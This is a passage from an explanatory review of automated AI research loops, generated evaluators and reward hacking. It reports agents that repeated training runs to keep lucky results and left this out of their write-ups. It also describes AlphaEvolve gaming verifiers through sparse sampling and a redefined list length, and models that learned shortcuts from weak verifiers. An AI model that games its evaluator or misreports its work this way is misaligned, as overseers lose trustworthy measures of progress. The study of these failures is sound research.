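Later versions of the model also chose more useful settings than the original did, perhaps because they could better diagnose their own weaknesses. But people had written the reward, the puzzle generator and the validation puzzles, and the model could not change any of them. Even if a poor choice of settings wasted a round of training, it could not make a wrong solution count as right.

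In *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a language model builds complete office-style tasks, including the evaluator, from a short description of a field of work and a list of available tools. It first writes a blueprint that lists the facts needed for the answer, a way to reach it and the criteria for success. It then creates the data and the evaluator from the blueprint. This order is meant to ensure that every task has a solution.

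In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asian suppliers are "hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to find the right deliveries in a table of 800 rows, calculate that 78 of 96 (81.25%) arrived on time, and compare this with a 90% target in another table. The environment contains traps, including an 85% target for a different measure and eight deliveries that belong to another region. The evaluator accepts any figure within one percentage point of 81.25%. An agent that wrongly includes the eight deliveries could still pass if six or seven of them were on time, so the evaluator also checks which records the agent used.

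AutoGym runs the solution on the finished data to calculate the correct answer, then repairs or discards inconsistent tasks, which can penalise a model for a correct answer during training. For one set, it generated 350 tasks and kept 280. The share that looked hard for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57% before the repairs to 39% afterwards, or from about 200 tasks to 109, so many of the tasks had seemed hard only because they were broken.

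Running the solution cannot catch every error. If the blueprint misrepresents the manager's question, the calculated answer and the evaluator will contain the same mistake, as can happen in LEARN-Opt. In AutoGym's main test, human inspectors therefore checked every task that remained after the repairs. They also checked whether the evaluator matched the question's intended meaning.

That check is hard to keep up as the number of tasks grows. Noronha and colleagues also generated 600 tasks in under ten hours, for roughly $100 to $200 per 50 tasks. If a person needed ten minutes to inspect each task, inspecting all of them would take 100 hours.

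Some developers already use generated tasks at a large scale. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built and documented pipelines that generate training data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. The team trained separate versions of its largest model in five areas, such as web search and tool use, with an evaluator scoring each attempt. It then merged the versions into one model, so a faulty evaluator in one area could affect the whole model.

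### Which decisions people still make

The systems differ most in what the model may write and in how a result becomes accepted.

| System | What the model writes | What people fix | How a result is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward function | Task, fitness function, number of rounds | Highest fitness score |
| Autoresearch | Training code | Metric and time limit | Lower error on unseen text |
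| Recursive's system | Training code and code for graphics processors | Benchmarks and metrics | Better score, after checks for reward hacking and luck |
| Weak-to-strong researchers | Training methods, including objectives | Problem, data, metric, starting directions | Higher PGR; people then test some ideas on new data |
| Follow-up with a monitor | Training methods and data | Benchmarks, rules, training budget | Approval by monitor models, then benchmark scores |
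| Puzzle designer | Settings of the puzzle generator | Reward, generator, validation puzzles | Every permitted setting goes into the next round |
| AutoGym | Task, environment and evaluator | Field of work, tools, range of difficulty | Automatic checks and repairs, then human inspection |

People choose the goal in all seven systems, and AutoGym is the only one in which a model writes the evaluator. The systems need almost no human help to propose changes and run tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

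The loop usually stops when it runs out of budget or stops improving. The follow-up with a monitor ends after 48 hours or when scores level off, and AutoGym stops adjusting its tasks when the trained model's performance settles or it reaches a limit. These rules work when a score measures progress well, but they are less useful when someone has to judge whether a line of research has failed or needs a different approach.

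### Research that needs a new idea

Agents have done much worse on tasks that call for an original method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their techniques with self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced this method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

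On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably, and part of its score came from outside the method. Owen and Bye corrected for both and lowered the figure to 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own. Wen and colleagues saw the same exploit in the weak-to-strong experiments, and it accounted for most of the cheating in the follow-up. It appears across different tasks and in models from different companies, probably because it works on almost any noisy score and needs no flaw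 in the evaluator's code.

Newer models had probably seen the human method during training but did not match its performance. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, which its output did not mention. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several poor results. So carrying out a known idea was also difficult, at least on this task.

These results are consistent with the weak-to-strong experiments because the agents were compared with different human standards. In the weak-to-strong experiments, nine agents beat what two people achieved by tuning old methods for a week, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to match an invention good enough to publish. The Epoch AI test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

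*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed score. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

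The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then dismissed those directions after tests on small or artificial datasets. Their papers presented these weak negative results as substantial findings.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample. However, many of the reviewers' complaints had already appeared in automated reviews that the agents requested during the work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

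Much of the trouble lay in deciding which results to accept and when to stop. The other systems use a fixed score for both decisions. Over dozens of rounds, the automated reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings but kept to the same approach. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

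## What happens when an autonomous loop exploits its evaluator?

An autonomous loop with a fixed score needs less of the judgement that those research agents lacked, but it can exploit flaws in how the score is calculated. Any flaw in the evaluator can raise the score of a bad result, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring results will tend to keep it. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow ones.

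### Why a larger search finds more errors

Suppose a language model writes many candidate programs. Their true quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator scores each program, but every score contains a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10:

> score = true quality + error

The loop sees only the score and keeps the program with the highest one. A high score can come from high quality or a lucky error, and the winner usually has some of each. If both follow a bell curve, the winner looks like this on average:

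| | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 71.8 | 95.8 |
| True quality | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Error | 10.9 | 22.9 |

The average error across all the programs is zero, but the winner of the larger search has an error of almost 23 points. The larger search still finds a better program, so it is worth running, but only half of the winner's apparent lead over the average program is real.

Now suppose that one program in 500 triggers a bug in the evaluator and scores 200, although its true quality is 0. A search of ten programs has a 2% chance of including one of these, so the winner's true quality still averages about 60. A search of 1,000 has an 86% chance, so its winner usually scores 200, but the winner's true quality averages only about 10.

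Retesting the winner corrects for luck but not for the bug, which inflates the score every time. Real loops also build new candidates from high-scoring ones, so they can find a loophole far sooner than random sampling would.

### What the theory rules out

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied whether a proxy reward can leave nothing to exploit. They call a proxy unhackable if no policy change that increases it can decrease the true reward. A constant proxy passes this test but is useless for training. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does also passes. They asked whether any proxy between these two extremes is unhackable.

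One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because no change in which rooms it cleans improves the proxy while making the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen.

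Even the first proxy fails once the robot can vary how often it cleans each room. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, averages 0.6 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day averages 1.5 on the true reward but only 0.5 on the proxy, so training on the proxy would favour the robot that cleans less.

The main theorem shows that this problem is general. A policy's expected total reward is:

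> J = the sum, over all states s and actions a, of R(s, a) × n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times weighted less. Because the formula is linear, each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible visit counts. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. This argument applies to any set that contains a policy and every small variation of it. Policies that can adjust the probability of each action form such a set. In any such set, an unhackable proxy must be constant or rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

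The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing else about how the environment works. The result still holds if the policies are limited to those that score close to the maximum, or to those that behave almost predictably.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Eureka's fitness function compares a finite list of trained policies, so an imperfect fitness function could in principle be safe for that list. But the theorem does not give a practical way to find one, because the construction starts from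 the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators. If a simulator and reality rank policies differently, and the range of policies is broad enough, some policy will beat another in simulation and lose to it in reality. Most systems that write reward functions train their policies in simulation, so they face this problem as well as an imperfect reward.

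Proxies can still be useful despite these theorems, because a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would score badly on dishwashing, but training is very unlikely to find that behaviour, so the misranking does no harm. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which training on deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

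*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than a reference policy, such as the one in use before training. In the numerical example, the average program can serve as the reference. Without the bug, the winner of the larger search beats it by 23 points, so the noisy score is still useful. With the bug, the winner does about 40 points worse.

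### Loopholes in program search

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. In some cases, a condition had to hold everywhere, but the verifier checked it only at certain points.

Suppose, for example, that a function must be positive for every x between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Consider this function:

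> f(x) = 1 − 5 × sin²(100πx)

A function can equal 1 at every tested point and fall to −4 halfway between neighbouring points. A program that returns this function passes the check, and the forbidden negative values may let it beat every valid answer. Testing more points narrows the gaps but does not remove them.

A program can also exploit a verifier that accepts approximate answers. In a 2025 blog post about the project, Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, describes a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A program can satisfy such a check by placing corners almost on top of one another, so that the distances between them are all close to zero.

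*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". These programs are written in Python, which lets a program define its own type of list and choose what the standard length function returns for it. If the score depends on how many points a list contains, a list of three points can then count as a thousand.

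This exploit worked even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator. The evaluator ran as written, but it relied on an object that the candidate program had supplied. Protecting the evaluator's code is therefore not enough if the code uses what it receives without checking it. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiments also left the evaluator's code unchanged when they worked out the correct labels from their scores.

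Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, but do not give a rate. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians could have a language model check each set-up for known loopholes before starting, but new loopholes still appeared during the runs.

### How one false score spreads

A false score does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single round of tests. In AlphaEvolve, the language model builds on the better-scoring programs, so one with an inflated score is likely to become a parent. If its offspring keep the code that triggers the evaluator's flaw, they get inflated scores too. Programs that don't exploit the flaw then rank lower, so the model receives them less often and they gradually drop out of the search.

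Keeping several separate populations delays this but may not prevent it. Suppose FunSearch is running ten populations and one of them finds a loophole that scores higher than any legitimate program can. That population will survive every restart, because restarts replace only the worse half. If each restarted population is copied from a randomly chosen survivor, the number of populations with the loophole roughly doubles every four hours at first. All ten will usually have it within 16 hours.

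The mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most can pass on a false result even more directly. Each program is a search method, and its score depends on how far it improves the best construction found so far. If that construction is invalid but has an inflated score, later programs start from it and try to improve it. A valid construction that would have set a record no longer counts as an improvement.

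Fixing the evaluator partway through a run therefore does not undo the damage. The stored programs and constructions still need new scores, and the search may already have discarded legitimate solutions it should have built on.

### A search that climbed its own noise

Random error can mislead a search even when the evaluator has no loophole. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and scored them by a weighted error rate on validation data.

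The error on held-out test data also fell, but by less than the validation results suggested. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from lucky random seeds. To reduce this noise, they had the evaluator train each design with several seeds.

They later retrained the final design on their full training data. Its weighted test error was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the kind of probe the search had started from, so the search did find a real improvement. But the gain was uneven, as the share of attacks that each probe missed shows:

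| Type of attack | Starting probe | Evolved probe | Part of the search's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack requests in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Attack requests that another model had disguised | 43.4% | 27.6% | No |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) | 2.4% | 11.3% | No |

The largest gain was on a measure the search was optimising. One of the two measures outside the search improved, and the other got much worse. Neither change could have shown up in the validation score.

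The same researchers measured how much it helps to choose the best of many noisy results. They trained each of ten kinds of probe with 100 random seeds and picked the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with a middling seed, this reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The seed with the lowest test error would have reduced it by about 2.1 points. For one kind of probe, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the middling one.

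Another search in the project did find a loophole. AlphaEvolve was improving a prompt that makes a language model write jailbreaks. Some versions of the prompt led to jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. Kramár and colleagues closed the loophole by counting missing responses as failures.

### When the exploit becomes part of a trained model

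When a program found by a search exploits its evaluator, people can delete the program once they notice. When the evaluator supplies the reward for training, the model itself learns the exploit. The exploit may then carry over to other tasks, and in some experiments it has appeared alongside unrelated misbehaviour.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the answer gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still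 passes, but a list of names fails.

Each model received 1,000 puzzles. Models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers never took the shortcut. GPT-5 took it four times, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it 368 times. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. The extra effort also helped GPT-5 mini solve puzzles properly, raising its success on the hardest group from 8% to 44%.

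Some shortcuts were harder to spot. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote a rule that looked general but named several specific cars and classified any train containing one of them as eastbound.

These comparisons cannot show that the training caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many ways and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two open models from the Olmo 3 family had also been trained with automatic verifiers, and neither took the shortcut. But a version of the larger one with more of this training took it 13 times.

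In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the verifier that renames everything. In the copy trained with the simple verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple verifier's score kept rising while the renaming verifier's score levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed close to zero.

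The experiment used one kind of puzzle, one fairly small model and a single run with each verifier. It is still good evidence that a weak verifier can teach a model to cheat, because the verifier was the only intended difference between the runs. Timing also matters when monitoring training, since a comparison of the two scores at step 200 would have shown almost nothing wrong.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found similar gaps after converting nine small grid worlds into text for language models. Other researchers had designed these worlds in 2017 to study AI safety. In five of them, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted.

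In one of these grid worlds, called Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It receives the observed reward for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction. When Çağatan and Zhao trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on this reward, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest models, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, and there was no such gap.

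In another grid world, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers its hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Training therefore improved the intended behaviour here too, but by less than the observed reward suggested.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. The models find a nearby source of reward at once and then stop looking for anything better. The researchers tried giving separate credit for each step, encouraging exploration in the prompt, showing the model more of its past moves, and rewarding more varied output. None of these prevented the exploits. The prompts only delayed the shortcut, and a stronger reward for variety made the output incoherent.

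Better exploration might not have been enough for the smaller models in Boat Race, because completing laps would hardly have raised their observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the task. Its hidden reward was 48, but its observed reward was only 24, barely more than the smaller models earned by stepping back and forth.

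## Can people read a generated reward and predict what it will do?

People could prevent some of these exploits if they could predict them by reading the reward. Supporters of generated rewards say this is possible because the rewards are code, whereas a learned reward is spread across a neural network's weights. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) describes its rewards as code that "can be inspected and verified", and researchers make the same argument for Eureka and REvolve.

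This argument treats three abilities as one: saying what each term of a reward measures, predicting how a policy trained on it will behave, and spotting a mistake in it. A reader may have one without the others. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's. The results separated into two components, one for agreement on the features and their weights and one for agreement on the resulting policy. This suggests that a person can know what a reward contains and still expect the wrong behaviour.

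### Saying what each term measures

In GRACE, a language model is given recordings of an expert doing a task and of an untrained agent, and writes reward code that should score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search then revises the code, using the states that the code scored wrongly. In a test that combined many grid-world tasks, agents trained on a GRACE reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the tasks' own reward.

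Some of the published code is easy to follow. One reward teaches an agent to set a timer on a phone. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 once the whole time is correct.

The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is harder to read. It refers to "feature 0" and "feature 5" because GRACE had no description of the simulator, and its comments are not reliable. One comment announces a bonus when feature 0 is negative. If x is the value of that feature, the code adds:

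> 2 × min(0, x)

The code adds 2 × min(0, x) to the reward, where x is the feature's value. This term is never above zero, so a negative x lowers the reward. The code also subtracts 2 × max(0, x), which penalises positive values. Together the two terms equal −2 × |x|, which is highest when x is zero. Someone who trusted the code's comments would expect training to push x below zero.

Policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still performed well, averaging 2,143 on the simulator's own measure, compared with 2,212 for policies trained directly on that measure. So a policy's good performance is no evidence that the comments in its reward are correct.

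Names can mislead readers too. An early GRACE reward for the grid worlds gave "yellow" the number 3, which is the simulator's number for purple. A reader would miss the error unless they checked the simulator's colour table. The search corrected it using examples that the reward had scored wrongly.

Longer rewards are harder to understand, even when every term is accurate. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many ways of explaining a robot's reward to people. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload. Simplified summaries helped people understand the reward better than the remaining methods did, and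 reduced the workload in complex settings. A long generated reward may need a summary, but if a language model writes the summary, someone has to check it against the code, for the same reason that Hopper's comments need checking.

### Predicting the behaviour

People can predict the effect of a reward well when the task is small. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people without AI expertise a table of points, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot holds a suitcase, and asked which of three videos matched it. Each person did this for three tasks, and 91% of the answers were right, compared with 33% expected from guessing. A separate group of 15 wrote tables meant to produce a given behaviour, and only 47% of those tables were correct.

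The tasks had six or seven facts to track, four or five actions and no randomness, and the robot could not get stuck in a loop. The multiple-choice format also made prediction easier, because participants saw every candidate behaviour on the screen and did not have to imagine an unexpected one, such as holding a key forever.

Experts did much worse on a harder question. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world with food and water, and asked them to choose the reward that better reflected an expert's preferences. The researchers then checked which reward trained better agents. With only the reward functions and a ranked set of example attempts, the practitioners picked the better reward 65% of the time, and about half of them did no better than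 chance. One said it was very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The researchers deliberately included rewards that ranked individual situations sensibly but failed when added up over time, so 65% may understate how well experts do on ordinary rewards. These are also the mistakes that matter for safety, because they look reasonable to a reader. Reward flooding, in which small bonuses outweigh the goal, is another example.

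### The same code can lead to different behaviour

Prediction is difficult partly because behaviour depends on more than the reward's code. Many of the faulty Hungry-Thirsty rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues failed only in some layouts. Of the participants' rewards, 83% worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, and 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty. Each step of eating earns 0.5 more than waiting at the water, but once thirst returns, each hungry step on the walk back earns 0.55 less than waiting. When the food is far away, these losses outweigh the gains from eating, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. The same participant had warned, while working, that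 a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would cause this problem.

How well a reward works also depends on the training settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with each, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much each experience alters the policy, gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 rewards tested with four training algorithms, correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from one small grid world, and the researchers had already removed the most obviously faulty rewards from the larger set. Even so, someone who read the rewards without knowing the training settings would have had little basis for predicting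 which would work best.

### Comparing two rewards without training

Two rewards can also look quite different on the page and favour the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues designed a measure called EPIC to detect this without training a policy, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form, a step called canonicalisation, which removes any potential-based shaping. For a step from state s to state s′ with action a, the standard form is:

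> C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × M(s′) − M(s) − γ × m

M(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and m is the average of M over random states. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, and turns it into a distance:

> distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 when the standard forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exact opposites.

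Suppose an agent is either at a goal or away from it, and can choose where to be after each step. Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends at the goal. Reward B gives 4 for arriving, subtracts 4 for leaving, and gives 0 for staying put. The discount factor is 0.5, and all four possible steps count equally.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Standard form of A | Standard form of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
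| Away to away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Away to goal | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goal to away | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For reward B, M is −2 at the goal and 2 elsewhere (the average of 0 and 4), so m is 0. The standard form for arriving at the goal is therefore 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 1. Every value in B's standard form is exactly twice the corresponding value in A's, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. Both rewards favour going to the goal and staying there, although B gives no reward for staying. The raw rewards have a correlation of only 0.71.

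EPIC averages over random pairs of states, including jumps that could never happen in the real task, and the distance depends on which steps the user chooses to compare. It also doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. Adding a potential-based bonus for picking up a key gives a reward at distance 0 from the original, even if agents never find the goal without the bonus.

In 2024, Skalse and other colleagues introduced a successor called STARC, which uses the environment's actual rules. One version of its standard form is:

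> C(s, a) = the average, over the states s′ that can follow, of R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from s under a fixed reference policy. STARC divides each standard form by its overall size and measures the distance between the results, so doubling a reward does not change the distance. In the example, with a reference policy that moves at random, STARC gives the same standard forms as EPIC and a distance of 0.

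The STARC distance between two rewards gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss from optimising one when the other is the true reward. To compute it, the user must know how the environment responds to each action and calculate V, which is difficult in a large simulator. STARC compares what the rewards favour, not what a particular training algorithm will learn from them.

Both measures need a second reward for comparison. They can show whether a revision changed what a reward favours, or how far a generated reward is from a trusted one. But Muslimani and colleagues point out that a designer usually has no correct reward to use as the reference.

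### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

Muslimani and colleagues use people's preferences as the reference instead. A person compares pairs of attempts at the task, and the program checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order. With no ties, the score is:

> alignment = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

In one of their examples, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked, even though the crash penalty looks like a strong deterrent. Most people would rather the car stayed parked. That pair is the only one of the six among these four options that the reward puts in the wrong order, so its score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The score weights all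 pairs equally, so a reward can do fairly well on it while being wrong about crashes.

The 11 practitioners picked the better Hungry-Thirsty reward 93% of the time when they could see this score, compared with 65% without it. The comparison favoured the score, because the "expert" ranking used to calculate it came from the same performance measure used to determine which reward was better.

In a follow-up that used a real person's preferences, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could read a description and pseudocode for each term, watch pairs of landings with the expert's preference marked, and see the total reward for each landing. Six of them also saw the alignment score. Their rewards trained landers that touched down on the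 pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The published spread suggests that one of those five produced a reward that nearly always worked, while the other four produced rewards that almost never did. The groups are very small, but having every term explained was not enough for most of those five to choose weights that worked.

### Can the structure of the code predict its performance?

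A program might find patterns in generated code that people miss. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to optimisation algorithms rather than rewards. The system measures structural features of each algorithm a language model writes, such as the number of parameters and the number of separate paths through the code. A statistical model then learns how these features relate to performance in the algorithms tested so far. The system picks the most influential feature and asks the language model to increase or decrease it in the next version.

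In a small experiment with five runs per method, the guided search improved faster at first but ended at about the same level as the ordinary search. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The advice was nearly always to increase a feature, most often a measure of complexity. Van Stein and colleagues caution that this pattern is specific to their benchmark, and that the features may not cause the better performance.

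Predicting a score from the shape of the code does not require understanding what the code does. If the same pattern held for rewards, a search guided by such predictions would favour longer, more complicated code, which Sanneman and Shah's results suggest people would understand less well.

### What an audit of the code can find

Supporters of readable rewards can reply that an audit may be useful without predicting everything. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that people may need to run the full training process to find out whether an opaque learned reward matches their intentions. Reading a reward's code can reveal some faults much earlier.

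GRACE's timer reward searches the user's request for digits and defaults to one minute if it finds none. An agent asked for a timer of "half an hour" would therefore earn full reward for setting it to one minute. Tests that used only requests with digits would never reveal this flaw. A reader can find the flaw in one line of code and confirm it by running the function on that phrase, without training anything. A developer can also run a neural network on chosen inputs, but its weights do not show which inputs to try.

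*Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a case where reading the reward would help. A self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for a person walking two dogs. Several rewards fit this behaviour, including one for stopping when there is a pedestrian with a dog and one for stopping when there is a pedestrian or a dog. Only the second makes the car stop for a dog without a pedestrian. In the paper's method, the system explains a learned reward at chosen moments by showing how much each feature contributed, and a person approves or rejects the explanation. In code, the two rewards could differ by a single word, "and" or "or", which a careful reader could question straight away.

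Missing conditions are harder to notice because every line of the reward can be correct. The reader has to compare the code with the task to find what is missing. In a task that required opening two doors in a set order, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order. In another, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping two objects, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that these errors are easy to fix by adding a suitable failed attempt to the examples, but someone has to realise which failure to add.

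An audit is therefore most useful for finding faults that show up in a single situation, such as a wrong sign, a bad default or a mistaken condition. It is much less useful for finding faults that appear only when rewards add up over many steps, as the studies of experts show. The work is also manageable, because people need to read only the reward they plan to use, however many the search generated.

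The advantage shrinks when a reward depends on images or sound, which are hard to process in ordinary code. Sapora and colleagues suggest that future rewards could call an object detector or include a small neural network for the parts that are hard to program. A reader could follow the code up to that call, but would have to test the network separately.

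## How can the behaviour be verified before it is relied on?

Reading a reward can reveal some faults before training, but others appear only in the trained policy. Developers can run several further checks, and each rules out different problems.

| Check | What passing it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reward code runs | It uses variables that exist | It may reward the wrong thing |
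| The reward has a proven property | For example, added bonuses do not change the best policy | The original reward may be wrong, or training may not find the best policy |
| The policy passes held-out tests | It works in conditions like those tested | It may fail rarely, or in other conditions |
| The policy obeys a formal constraint | It never breaks a stated rule, if the model of the robot is accurate | The model may be inaccurate, or the rule incomplete |

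Reward code that scores turning left as moving forward will still run, so running it rules out very few mistakes. Held-out tests rule out more, but they rely on an evaluator, which can also be faulty.

### A guarantee for added rewards

Potential-based shaping, which prevents reward flooding, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it never changes which policy is best. The argument takes only a few lines. Call the states that the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. As before, each step adds γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), where Φ is the value given to a state. With discounting, the added rewards sum to:

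> [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

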